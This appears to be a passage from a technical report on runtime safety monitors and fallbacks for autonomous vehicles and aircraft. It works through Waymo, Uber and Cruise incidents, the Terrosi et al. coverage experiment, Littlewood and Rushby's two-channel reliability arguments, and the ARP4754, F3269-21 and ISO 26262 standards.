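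Waymo published its own explanation a few days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they went through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

For example, if 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day with ten requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If 200 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Each car is behaving cautiously, and a test with one car would not have revealed the problem, because the harm comes from many cars needing the same scarce help for the same reason.

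California has since written rules that a fleet could not obey if stopping were its only fallback. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* states that driverless vehicles may not enter a declared emergency area and that any already inside must leave. According to Transport Topics, companies must also report immobilised vehicles, which should give regulators better figures than those for December 2025.

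### One second of delay in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, published in 2019, reconstructs the software's behaviour to a fraction of a second.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified a bicycle directly ahead and determined that a collision was imminent.

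Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking, so they had programmed the software to delay its response at this point for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the car would brake as hard as its design allowed only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. By then the car could no longer avoid the collision, so it sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

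The delay mattered even though the car probably could no longer have avoided her. A car moving at 19 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs nearly 26 metres to stop, and only 22 were left. But if the brakes had taken effect 0.2 seconds after the hazard was clear, this rough calculation gives an impact at about 10 m/s (23 miles per hour), which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. Under a safety rule that treats every collision as equally catastrophic, braking has no benefit once a collision is certain, and Uber's car behaved much as if it followed such a rule.

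The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving, partly to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have moved. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Simulations by the manufacturer deserve some caution, but one would expect this result from a simple device that did not depend on Uber's labels.

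That left only the operator to brake in an emergency. She had been looking at her phone, looked up about a second before the impact, and braked only after it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

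On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The car's collision-detection software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it commanded the car to pull out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was.

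Pulling over is a sensible fallback because, as noted above, a stationary car in a traffic lane is dangerous. But a car should pull over only if nobody is under it or touching it. The software did not establish this before moving the car, and the move undid an intervention that had already worked. The sensors on most cars have a poor view of the space underneath the car.

A safer default after any contact that might involve a person is to stay still until there is positive evidence that the way is clear. A car that has only clipped a traffic cone may then block a lane until somebody arrives. That seems acceptable, because collisions with people are far worse than delays and following drivers can usually see a stopped car.

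California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that same month. According to a California State Assembly document, the company has lost both its permit to deploy and its permit to test without a human operator. Regulators now also examine what a car does after a crash. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* covered both the car's caution before the impact and its response afterward.

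### Slowing down for a flood

A monitor can recognise a hazard and still respond too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted in May, states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". According to The Washington Times (2026), this happened in San Antonio and the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

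The recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles, describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop when the car detects such a flood on a faster road. The mention of faster roads suggests a compromise, because stopping is more dangerous there than on a quiet street, but this is a guess. The software may equally have classified the water as shallow enough, or the engineers may never have given it a rule for stopping.

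Slowing down in front of a possible flood gives the sensors more time and makes a later stop easier. But it has to lead to a decision while the car can still stop short of the water, or the car may drive into a flood that is too deep. Suppose the car slows to 5 m/s and can then brake at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay. It travels 2.5 metres during the delay and another 2.5 metres while braking, so it must brake if the depth is still unknown when the water is 5 metres away.

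Waymo first reduced operation, using weather controls and map changes on the day of the incident to keep its cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. In May, it was still promising a final remedy in its recall report. That month, CBS News reports, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Restrictions based on forecasts and maps can't keep cars out of floods that nobody expected.

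### Which hazard comes first

Two other Waymo recalls concern cars that had more than one thing to respond to. The first involved cars that had stopped for school buses. Waymo designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other vehicles with priority, and in August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With that software, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains, a stopped car might calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

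The courtesy feature had caused no such problem before a change to one component activated a bad rule in another. A separate monitor with the rule "stay stopped while the stop arm is out" would have depended on detecting the arm, not on the prediction.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 and reported 12 traffic citations but no collisions. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* gives the number of vehicles as 2,895 and quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March 2026.

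The regulator's comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year then passed before the query. Most incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if their rate had dropped a great deal. Still, a complete remedy should have left very few incidents, and NHTSA is also asking what caused the later ones.

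The second recall concerns freeway construction. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

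The two explanations are harder to separate than they look, because the right priority depends on how sure the car is. Suppose a car can either brake hard in its lane, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody hits it from behind, or swerve between the cones. Swerving has a 1 in 20 chance of a collision if people are working there and 1 in 10,000 if the lane is empty. Even if the chance of workers is only 10%, the risk of swerving is

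0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051,

about five times the risk of braking. The swerve is the better choice only if the car is more than 98% sure that the lane is empty. Software that is 90% sure, and then proceeds as though it were certain, will swerve. These figures also count all collisions as equally bad, although hitting a worker on foot is likely to be worse than a collision between two cars.

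A fixed ranking of hazards has the same weakness. If "construction zone" always outranks "obstacle ahead", the car will stay out of an empty coned lane and hit a truck stopped in front of it. Comparing actions takes more work than ranking hazards, but it can reveal an option that avoids both hazards, such as braking early. A monitor simple enough to verify may have to use a ranking anyway, so engineers need to examine the cases where the lower-ranked hazard is deadlier.

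To fix the problem on freeways, Waymo changed the priorities, improved recognition, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and gave remote workers more ways to help. All the driverless vehicles had these changes by 29 June. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic the next day.

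The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the operations were an "imminent hazard" and that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. According to CBS News, the DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo told KPBS that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it has temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

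### What the recall reports leave out

None of these records shows whether a safety monitor failed. All three Waymo recall reports leave the cause field blank and list the entire driving system as the defective component. They do not mention a separate monitor, its thresholds, or whether it could overrule the planner. When the car slowed for the flood, a monitor may have limited the speed, or the planner may have reduced it. A monitor could also have requested a full stop and been overridden by another rule.

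The repair depends on this difference. If a monitor had the right rule but no authority to enforce it, Waymo needs to change which component makes the final decision. If no component had a rule for stopping, a monitor with more authority would not have helped. The NTSB could distinguish such possibilities in the Uber case because it had the software's log and the engineers' explanation of the design. A recall report is a legal notice of a defect and is not meant to distinguish them.

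The reports also cover only failures, not the floods at which a car stopped or the construction zones it avoided, so they give no failure rate. NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013*, which preceded the school-bus recall, notes that Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, a fault that occurs once in a million miles would occur about twice a week.

### Acting before the hazard is certain

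Waiting for confirmation, as Uber's software did, is reasonable if the vehicle can still stop in time afterwards, but a fixed wait ignores how much distance is left. A car travelling at 19 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop. If the hazard is 50 metres away, the monitor can spend up to about 1.3 seconds checking. At 26 metres it must brake immediately, and every further tenth of a second of delay raises the impact speed.

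The monitor can also gain time to check an alarm by braking gently at first. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² during a one-second check, it travels 18 metres and slows to 17 m/s. A full stop then takes another 20.6 metres, for a total of 38.6 metres, compared with 44.8 metres if the car had kept its original speed during the check. If the alarm is false, the passengers feel mild braking and the car loses about a second.

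This works because gentle braking is easy to undo. An intervention that is hard to reverse, such as firing a drone's parachute or swerving onto a shoulder, should require stronger evidence, and so should ending an intervention. Both the Cruise car and the cars at the school buses were already stationary when they made the dangerous decision to move, and waiting longer would have done little harm. A monitor could reasonably require much more evidence to let a vehicle start moving near people than to stop it.

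### Whether a person can take over in time

The alert in Tempe gave the operator a fifth of a second. Experiments suggest that people need much longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them at random moments to take back control, with no emergency. The median driver needed about 4.5 seconds with nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26.

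At that speed, a car travels 140 metres in 4.5 seconds and about 800 metres in 26 seconds. If its sensors can detect an obstacle 150 metres ahead and it immediately signals the driver to take over, the median driver does so with roughly ten metres left. A handover can work for an event that is predictable well in advance, such as the end of a mapped area, but the car has to brake by itself for an obstacle that has just come into view.

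People in a real emergency may respond faster than Eriksson and Stanton's drivers, who had no reason to hurry, but they may not respond well, because a driver can take the wheel before understanding the traffic. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse.

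Designers therefore need a fallback for drivers who never respond. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, normally requires the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over, and then to stop. Ten seconds would have been enough for most of the drivers in the simulator, but not for the slowest. The automation must also be able to keep driving safely for those ten seconds after it detects a reason to hand over control. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 360 metres in that time.

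Remote workers usually advise the car instead of steering it, so they are useful mainly when it can wait safely for an answer. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus that was loading children, sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and waited. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not explain why the worker answered "No". Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the worker replied, which may have made the scene look like normal traffic.

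Here the handover failed even though there was plenty of time, because one wrong answer from a remote worker was enough to release the car. Waymo could let a worker's answer keep a car stopped but require a second check before that answer lets it pass a possible school bus. The second check might be another worker's answer, or confirmation that the car's cameras no longer show a stop arm. If the two disagreed, the car would wait until the bus had left.

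## How much safety does a monitor add, and how is that shown?

An intervention that usually works still lets some accidents through. Coverage is the probability that the monitor prevents harm once the primary controller has created a hazardous situation. The accident rate is then

accident rate = rate of hazardous situations × (1 − coverage).

If a controller creates 10⁻³ hazardous situations an hour, or one every 1,000 hours, and the monitor's coverage is 99%, there are 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour, or one every 100,000 hours.

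In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue that coverage depends on the controller as well as on the monitor. They therefore call the formula's apparent advantage illusory, because engineers cannot measure its two factors separately by assessing the monitor once and then finding only a new hazard rate for each new version of the controller.

### Why coverage depends on the controller

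Suppose the robot in the earlier wall example has a monitor that brakes in time on dry floors but too late on wet ones. In a million hours, the controller drives at a wall 1,000 times, ten of them on a wet floor. The monitor prevents 990 of the 1,000 collisions, so coverage is 99%.

Engineers then retrain the controller. It now drives at a wall 200 times in a million hours, but it has learned a shortcut through a loading bay where the floor is often wet. Twenty of the 200 approaches happen there, so the monitor's coverage falls to 90%. The accident rate is now 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, twice what it was, even though the controller by itself is five times safer and the monitor is unchanged.

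Coverage can fall without an increase in accidents. If retraining had removed 800 approaches on dry floors but kept the ten on wet floors, coverage would have fallen to 95% and there would still have been ten accidents. With an unchanged monitor, accidents increase only if the new controller creates more situations the monitor cannot handle.

The worst-case argument for the wall rule assumes that the brakes work as modelled, and it still holds after the controller is retrained. But the controller influences how often the robot drives in places where the brakes don't work as modelled, so retraining may change the measured coverage.

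### A safer driver in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. Their controller was a single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that handled everything from perception to steering. Their monitor used no machine learning. It located obstacles with a LiDAR that the controller did not use, estimated their relative speed from two successive scans, and braked when waiting any longer would leave the car too little distance to stop. The team saved the controller at five stages of training and kept the monitor the same.

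Each of the five versions drove 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A trip ended when the car reached its destination or crashed.

The researchers first ran every trip without the monitor and recorded the controller's actions. They replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a known crash, and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. Without this restriction, a false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. Braking similarly changed later events in Cluitmans's simulations.

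Without the monitor, crashes in the lightest traffic fell from 0.95 per kilometre for the first version to 0.29 for the fifth, though not steadily. The monitor reduced crashes for all five versions. The table compares the second and fifth versions, which drove best.

| Traffic | Version 2 alone (crashes per km) | Coverage | Version 2 with monitor | Version 5 alone (crashes per km) | Coverage | Version 5 with monitor |
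|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, version 5 crashed less than version 2 when driving alone but more when the monitor was on. With twice the vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the monitor. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre for version 2 to 0.174 for version 5. Assuming that the coverage measured on version 2 still applied to version 5 would have led to a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

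The 4% difference in the lightest traffic could easily be chance. The fall in coverage from 76% to 57% is much harder to attribute to chance, because each version's figure is based on 600 trips. Training helped overall, since with the monitor, version 5 crashed less than version 1 at every level of traffic. An engineer who compared only those two versions would therefore have noticed nothing wrong.

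With twice the vehicles, the monitor's false alarm rate (the share of harmless moments in which it raised an alert) was 0.4% for version 1 and 0.8% for version 5. So this rate also depends on both the monitor and the version of the system it monitors.

The system tested drove very badly. Even version 5 crashed about every two to three kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars. They present the results as proof that the effect can happen, and say that it could be common or rare in practice. All five versions also came from one training run, and another might not have produced the reversal.

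The experiment favoured the monitor in one respect, because its design did not allow an intervention to cause a crash, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. A controller that had learned to complete bold manoeuvres safely on its own could have more accidents with a monitor that kept braking partway through them.

The paper also suggests that training the controller on the monitor's alerts could worsen the loss of coverage. A plausible reason is that the controller would learn to avoid the situations the monitor recognises, but not the ones it misses.

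An independent replication with a mature controller would be valuable, but the paper by Terrosi and colleagues seems to have attracted little follow-up. The University of Florence's repository lists six Scopus citations for it.

### What failure-free hours can show

The direct way to establish an accident rate is to operate the complete system, monitor included, and count. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ an hour, the chance of having none in n hours is e^(−λn). This chance is 5% when λn is about 3. So n hours without an accident rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about

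3/n.

Driving 300,000 hours without an accident supports a claim that a fleet's accident rate is at most 10⁻⁵ per hour. This limit is 3/n, where n is the number of hours driven, and one accident in that time would raise it to about 4.7/n. Supporting the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require three billion hours without an accident.

Measuring the controller's hazard rate and the monitor's coverage separately can take about a hundredth of the driving needed to measure the accident rate directly, provided the monitor is tested on the kinds of hazards this particular controller creates, in the right proportions. If the controller creates no hazardous situation in 3,000 hours, its hazard rate is probably below 10⁻³ an hour. If the monitor then handles 300 simulated hazards without a miss, it probably misses fewer than 1%. Multiplying these two limits suggests a limit of 10⁻⁵ accidents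 an hour. Hazards recorded from an earlier version of the controller measure the monitor's coverage for that version, which may differ from its coverage for the current one.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the system stays the same for all n hours. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, for a total of 300,000 hours a month. If the manufacturer retrains the controller every month, a clean record can support a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour at best, and only on the day when a new version replaces the version it describes. The manufacturer can still use the older hours, but only with an argument that the new controller is at least as safe with this monitor as the old one was. Showing that the new controller drives better without the monitor is not enough.

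### Failures with a common cause

When testing cannot show that a system meets its safety target, engineers turn to redundancy. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why multiplying the failure rates of a controller and a monitor usually gives the wrong rate for both failing together. Multiplying assumes that the two fail independently. In careful experiments, programs written separately by different teams did not, because some inputs are difficult for everybody. So if a controller and a monitor each fail in one situation in 1,000, they can fail together more often than one time in a million.

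Suppose 1% of situations are foggy, and two obstacle detectors each fail in 10% of the foggy ones and never elsewhere. Each detector then fails once in 1,000 situations, and multiplying the two rates suggests that both fail together once in a million. But even if their failures in fog are independent, both fail in 10% × 10% = 1% of foggy situations, which is one situation in 10,000 overall, a hundred times more often. The general formula corrects the product by adding the covariance, which measures how much the situations that are difficult for one detector are also difficult for the other. In this example, the covariance accounts for nearly all of the joint failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers typically don't know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

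A shared sensor, map or set of training data can link the planner and monitor more directly. If a prohibited zone is missing from the map that both use, the planner will route the robot through it and the monitor will not flag the route. A learned monitor trained on the same images as the detector it checks may also have had no examples of an overturned truck. Processing between the sensor and the computers can also be a weak point. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. That software had no independent backup.

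People can also create the link on purpose, for good reasons. On 8 February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying over Europe from Hong Kong to London. The tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever one was rated healthier. Both had known faults. The one in use was calculating the right commands but could not send them.

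A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, and by its own criteria they had not. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel computer could determine the levels more accurately. The condition made the monitor depend on a correct diagnosis of the system it was monitoring. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended letting the device trigger the warning in every case.

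### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood became interested in a different kind of redundancy in the early 1990s, during the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so the system was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Either could shut the reactor down.

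Somebody might reasonably believe that such a simple system has no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. They then use the probability that it is not perfect. If the complex channel fails on a demand with probability p_A, and the simple channel is imperfect with probability p_B, then

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B.

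The argument has three steps:

1. A perfect simple channel always works, so the system can fail only when the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.
3. Imperfection is a permanent property of the simple channel's design. Learning that the channel is imperfect gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

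The third step does not work for two complex channels. If one channel fails in some situation, that situation is probably difficult, so the other channel is more likely to fail too.

The bound still leaves out faults that affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system has to do. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these:

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

With their example values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both channels to 10⁻⁴, the product would shrink a thousandfold to 10⁻⁸, but the total would only halve, because C would still be 10⁻⁵.

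The value of C is partly a convention. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below a limit of about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because some doubt always remains. The limit also has to allow for doubts that spread from one channel to the other. An assessor who sees the complex channel fail a test may begin to doubt that the requirements were understood, and so lose confidence in the simple channel too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", and still regard this dependence between beliefs about the two channels as a problem.

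### From shutdown systems to monitors

A nuclear protection system waits for a demand, whereas a car's controller drives all the time. For a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby therefore use rates:

rate of missed violations ≤ M + F × P.

F is the rate at which the controller violates a safety requirement, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. M is the rate of failures caused by anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor. If F is 10⁻³ per hour and P is 10⁻³, then F × P is 10⁻⁶ per hour.

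A perfect monitor catches every violation it is responsible for, whatever mix of violations the controller produces. So after retraining, engineers need a new value for F but can keep P.

Few of the monitors in the experiments described so far could qualify for this credit. Terrosi's monitor missed at least 24% of the crashes, so it was certainly imperfect, which makes P equal to 1 and the bound no better than with no monitor. The same applies to the robot's monitor if it has to handle wet floors, and to any learned monitor with a measured error rate. For these monitors, engineers can claim only the coverage they have measured, and only for the controller they used in the measurement.

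The evidence for possible perfection must cover the whole monitor. It can include a formal specification that captures the safety property, a proof that the program satisfies the specification, and testing without a single failure. Engineers can also generate the monitor automatically from the specification, as in runtime verification. A failure during testing invalidates the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel rather than repair it. They consider values of P between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. This is a serious weakness because the safety claim is proportional to P.

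The controller needs evidence too. Statistical testing can support claims of failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, if the testers choose cases in proportion to how often they occur in real operation and can reliably tell whether each one passed. Both conditions are hard to meet for a car on public roads.

### A perfect monitor of the wrong thing

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main flight displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second, and a monitor had received data showing this. Its designers had considered such values physically implausible and treated them as a sign that a data bus had failed, so the monitor reset the bus.

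The monitor met its specification, but the specification wrongly treated an implausible reading as proof of a broken bus. Littlewood and Rushby therefore distinguish a monitor's perfection from how well the property it checks represents the danger. How well it does so can vary by situation, so it needs its own reliability figure. A controller that brings the aircraft into unusual situations more often can lower that figure, so the retraining effect can also return this way.

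They recommend taking the property to be monitored from the system's safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, rather than from the requirements for individual software components. Aircraft software usually meets its component requirements, and the faults are often in the requirements themselves. On the A340, a monitor could have checked whether the fuel was properly distributed between the tanks. It would have raised the alarm much earlier than a warning about low fuel levels, probably with few false alarms.

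The evidence a monitor needs also depends on how much harm a false alarm can do. A needless fuel warning sends the pilots to a checklist, so a modest claim about false alarms is enough, but a needless reset that blanks the displays during a stall can destroy the aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that where a false intervention is serious, assessors may need the monitor's probability of imperfection to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless testing also shows that an imperfect monitor would rarely raise false alarms. For Flight 903, they conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution and that a more fault-tolerant bus would have been better.

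### What aviation accepts

Aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E. In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby reported that the guideline ARP4754 explicitly allowed a main channel developed to level C and a monitor developed to level A to satisfy the level A requirements together. This reduces the work on the complicated main channel, but the simpler monitor must still be developed to level A.

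ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, allows runtime assurance as an alternative to the conventional evidence for a complex function. That function may be a neural network, a non-deterministic algorithm or an automotive component whose source code is unavailable. The standard was written with unmanned aircraft in mind, and ASTM still listed this edition as active in March 2026.

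In return, the designer must develop the monitor, the fallback, the switch between controllers and the checks on incoming data to the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. The designer must also work out every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and make sure the system detects and handles failures in the monitor's components. The designer is advised, but not required, to keep the false alarm rate acceptable and to avoid using the monitor as a substitute for a well-designed controller.

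The standard also requires designers to determine coverage, but it uses the word differently, to mean the region of operation in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can deal with it. If a drone's monitor works at any height up to 120 metres and its parachute works only above 40 metres, the covered region is from 40 to 120 metres, and the drone may fly only there. A designer can meet this requirement without estimating the probability that an intervention succeeds.

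This difference matters when the complex function is retrained. ASTM expects manufacturers to upgrade the function after certification with few changes to the approval. That is reasonable if the monitor and fallback work everywhere in the covered region, whatever the function does, which is essentially a claim of possible perfection. If the monitor only usually works, Terrosi's results are a good reason to repeat the joint test after each upgrade.

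SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been jointly developing a standard for the learned component itself since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. According to their presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue is limited to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, up to level C. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, such as Terrosi's, would not be covered until a later issue.

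The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and a report on reinforcement learning due in June 2027. The level C limit would fit the older rule that pairs a level C channel with a level A monitor, so a learned function might eventually serve in a more critical role behind a conventional monitor. It is still unclear whether certifiers will accept that combination.

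The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published non-binding guidance in a 2024 concept paper for applicants who cannot fully explain a learned component or justify its training. They may compensate for the remaining risk with additional protection, such as a monitor on the component's output and a conventional backup. They must show which risks remain and that the added protection reduces them to an acceptable level.

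### What the car industry accepts

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, has integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest. Ordinary quality management (QM) ranks below level A. Designers can divide a level D requirement between two redundant elements, for example by developing the controller to QM and the monitor to level D, or both to level B. Each element must be able to satisfy the safety requirement by itself, and the designers must show that the two are sufficiently independent, which includes analysing common causes of failure. Dividing the requirement does not change the targets for random hardware failures.

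This credit reduces development effort but does not establish a probability of failure. It also suits faults better than errors of judgment, because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and a network that misclassifies a pedestrian as a statue in a clear image may be running exactly as its engineers built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as designed but not well enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts this approach to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Monitors and redundant channels are among the measures that can compensate for a learned component's errors. The standard gives no fixed credit for a monitor, so the manufacturer has to argue that the measure is effective against the errors it is supposed to control, and keep checking this once the vehicle is in use.

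UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, leaves still more to the manufacturer. It requires a safety case, which independent assessors examine, but prescribes no architecture. The manufacturer can claim only as much safety from a monitor as the evidence supports, including evidence about failures the monitor might share with the rest of the vehicle. The manufacturer also has to review the safety case when the vehicle changes. If it retrains the controller every month, it could have to justify the monitor's coverage each time.
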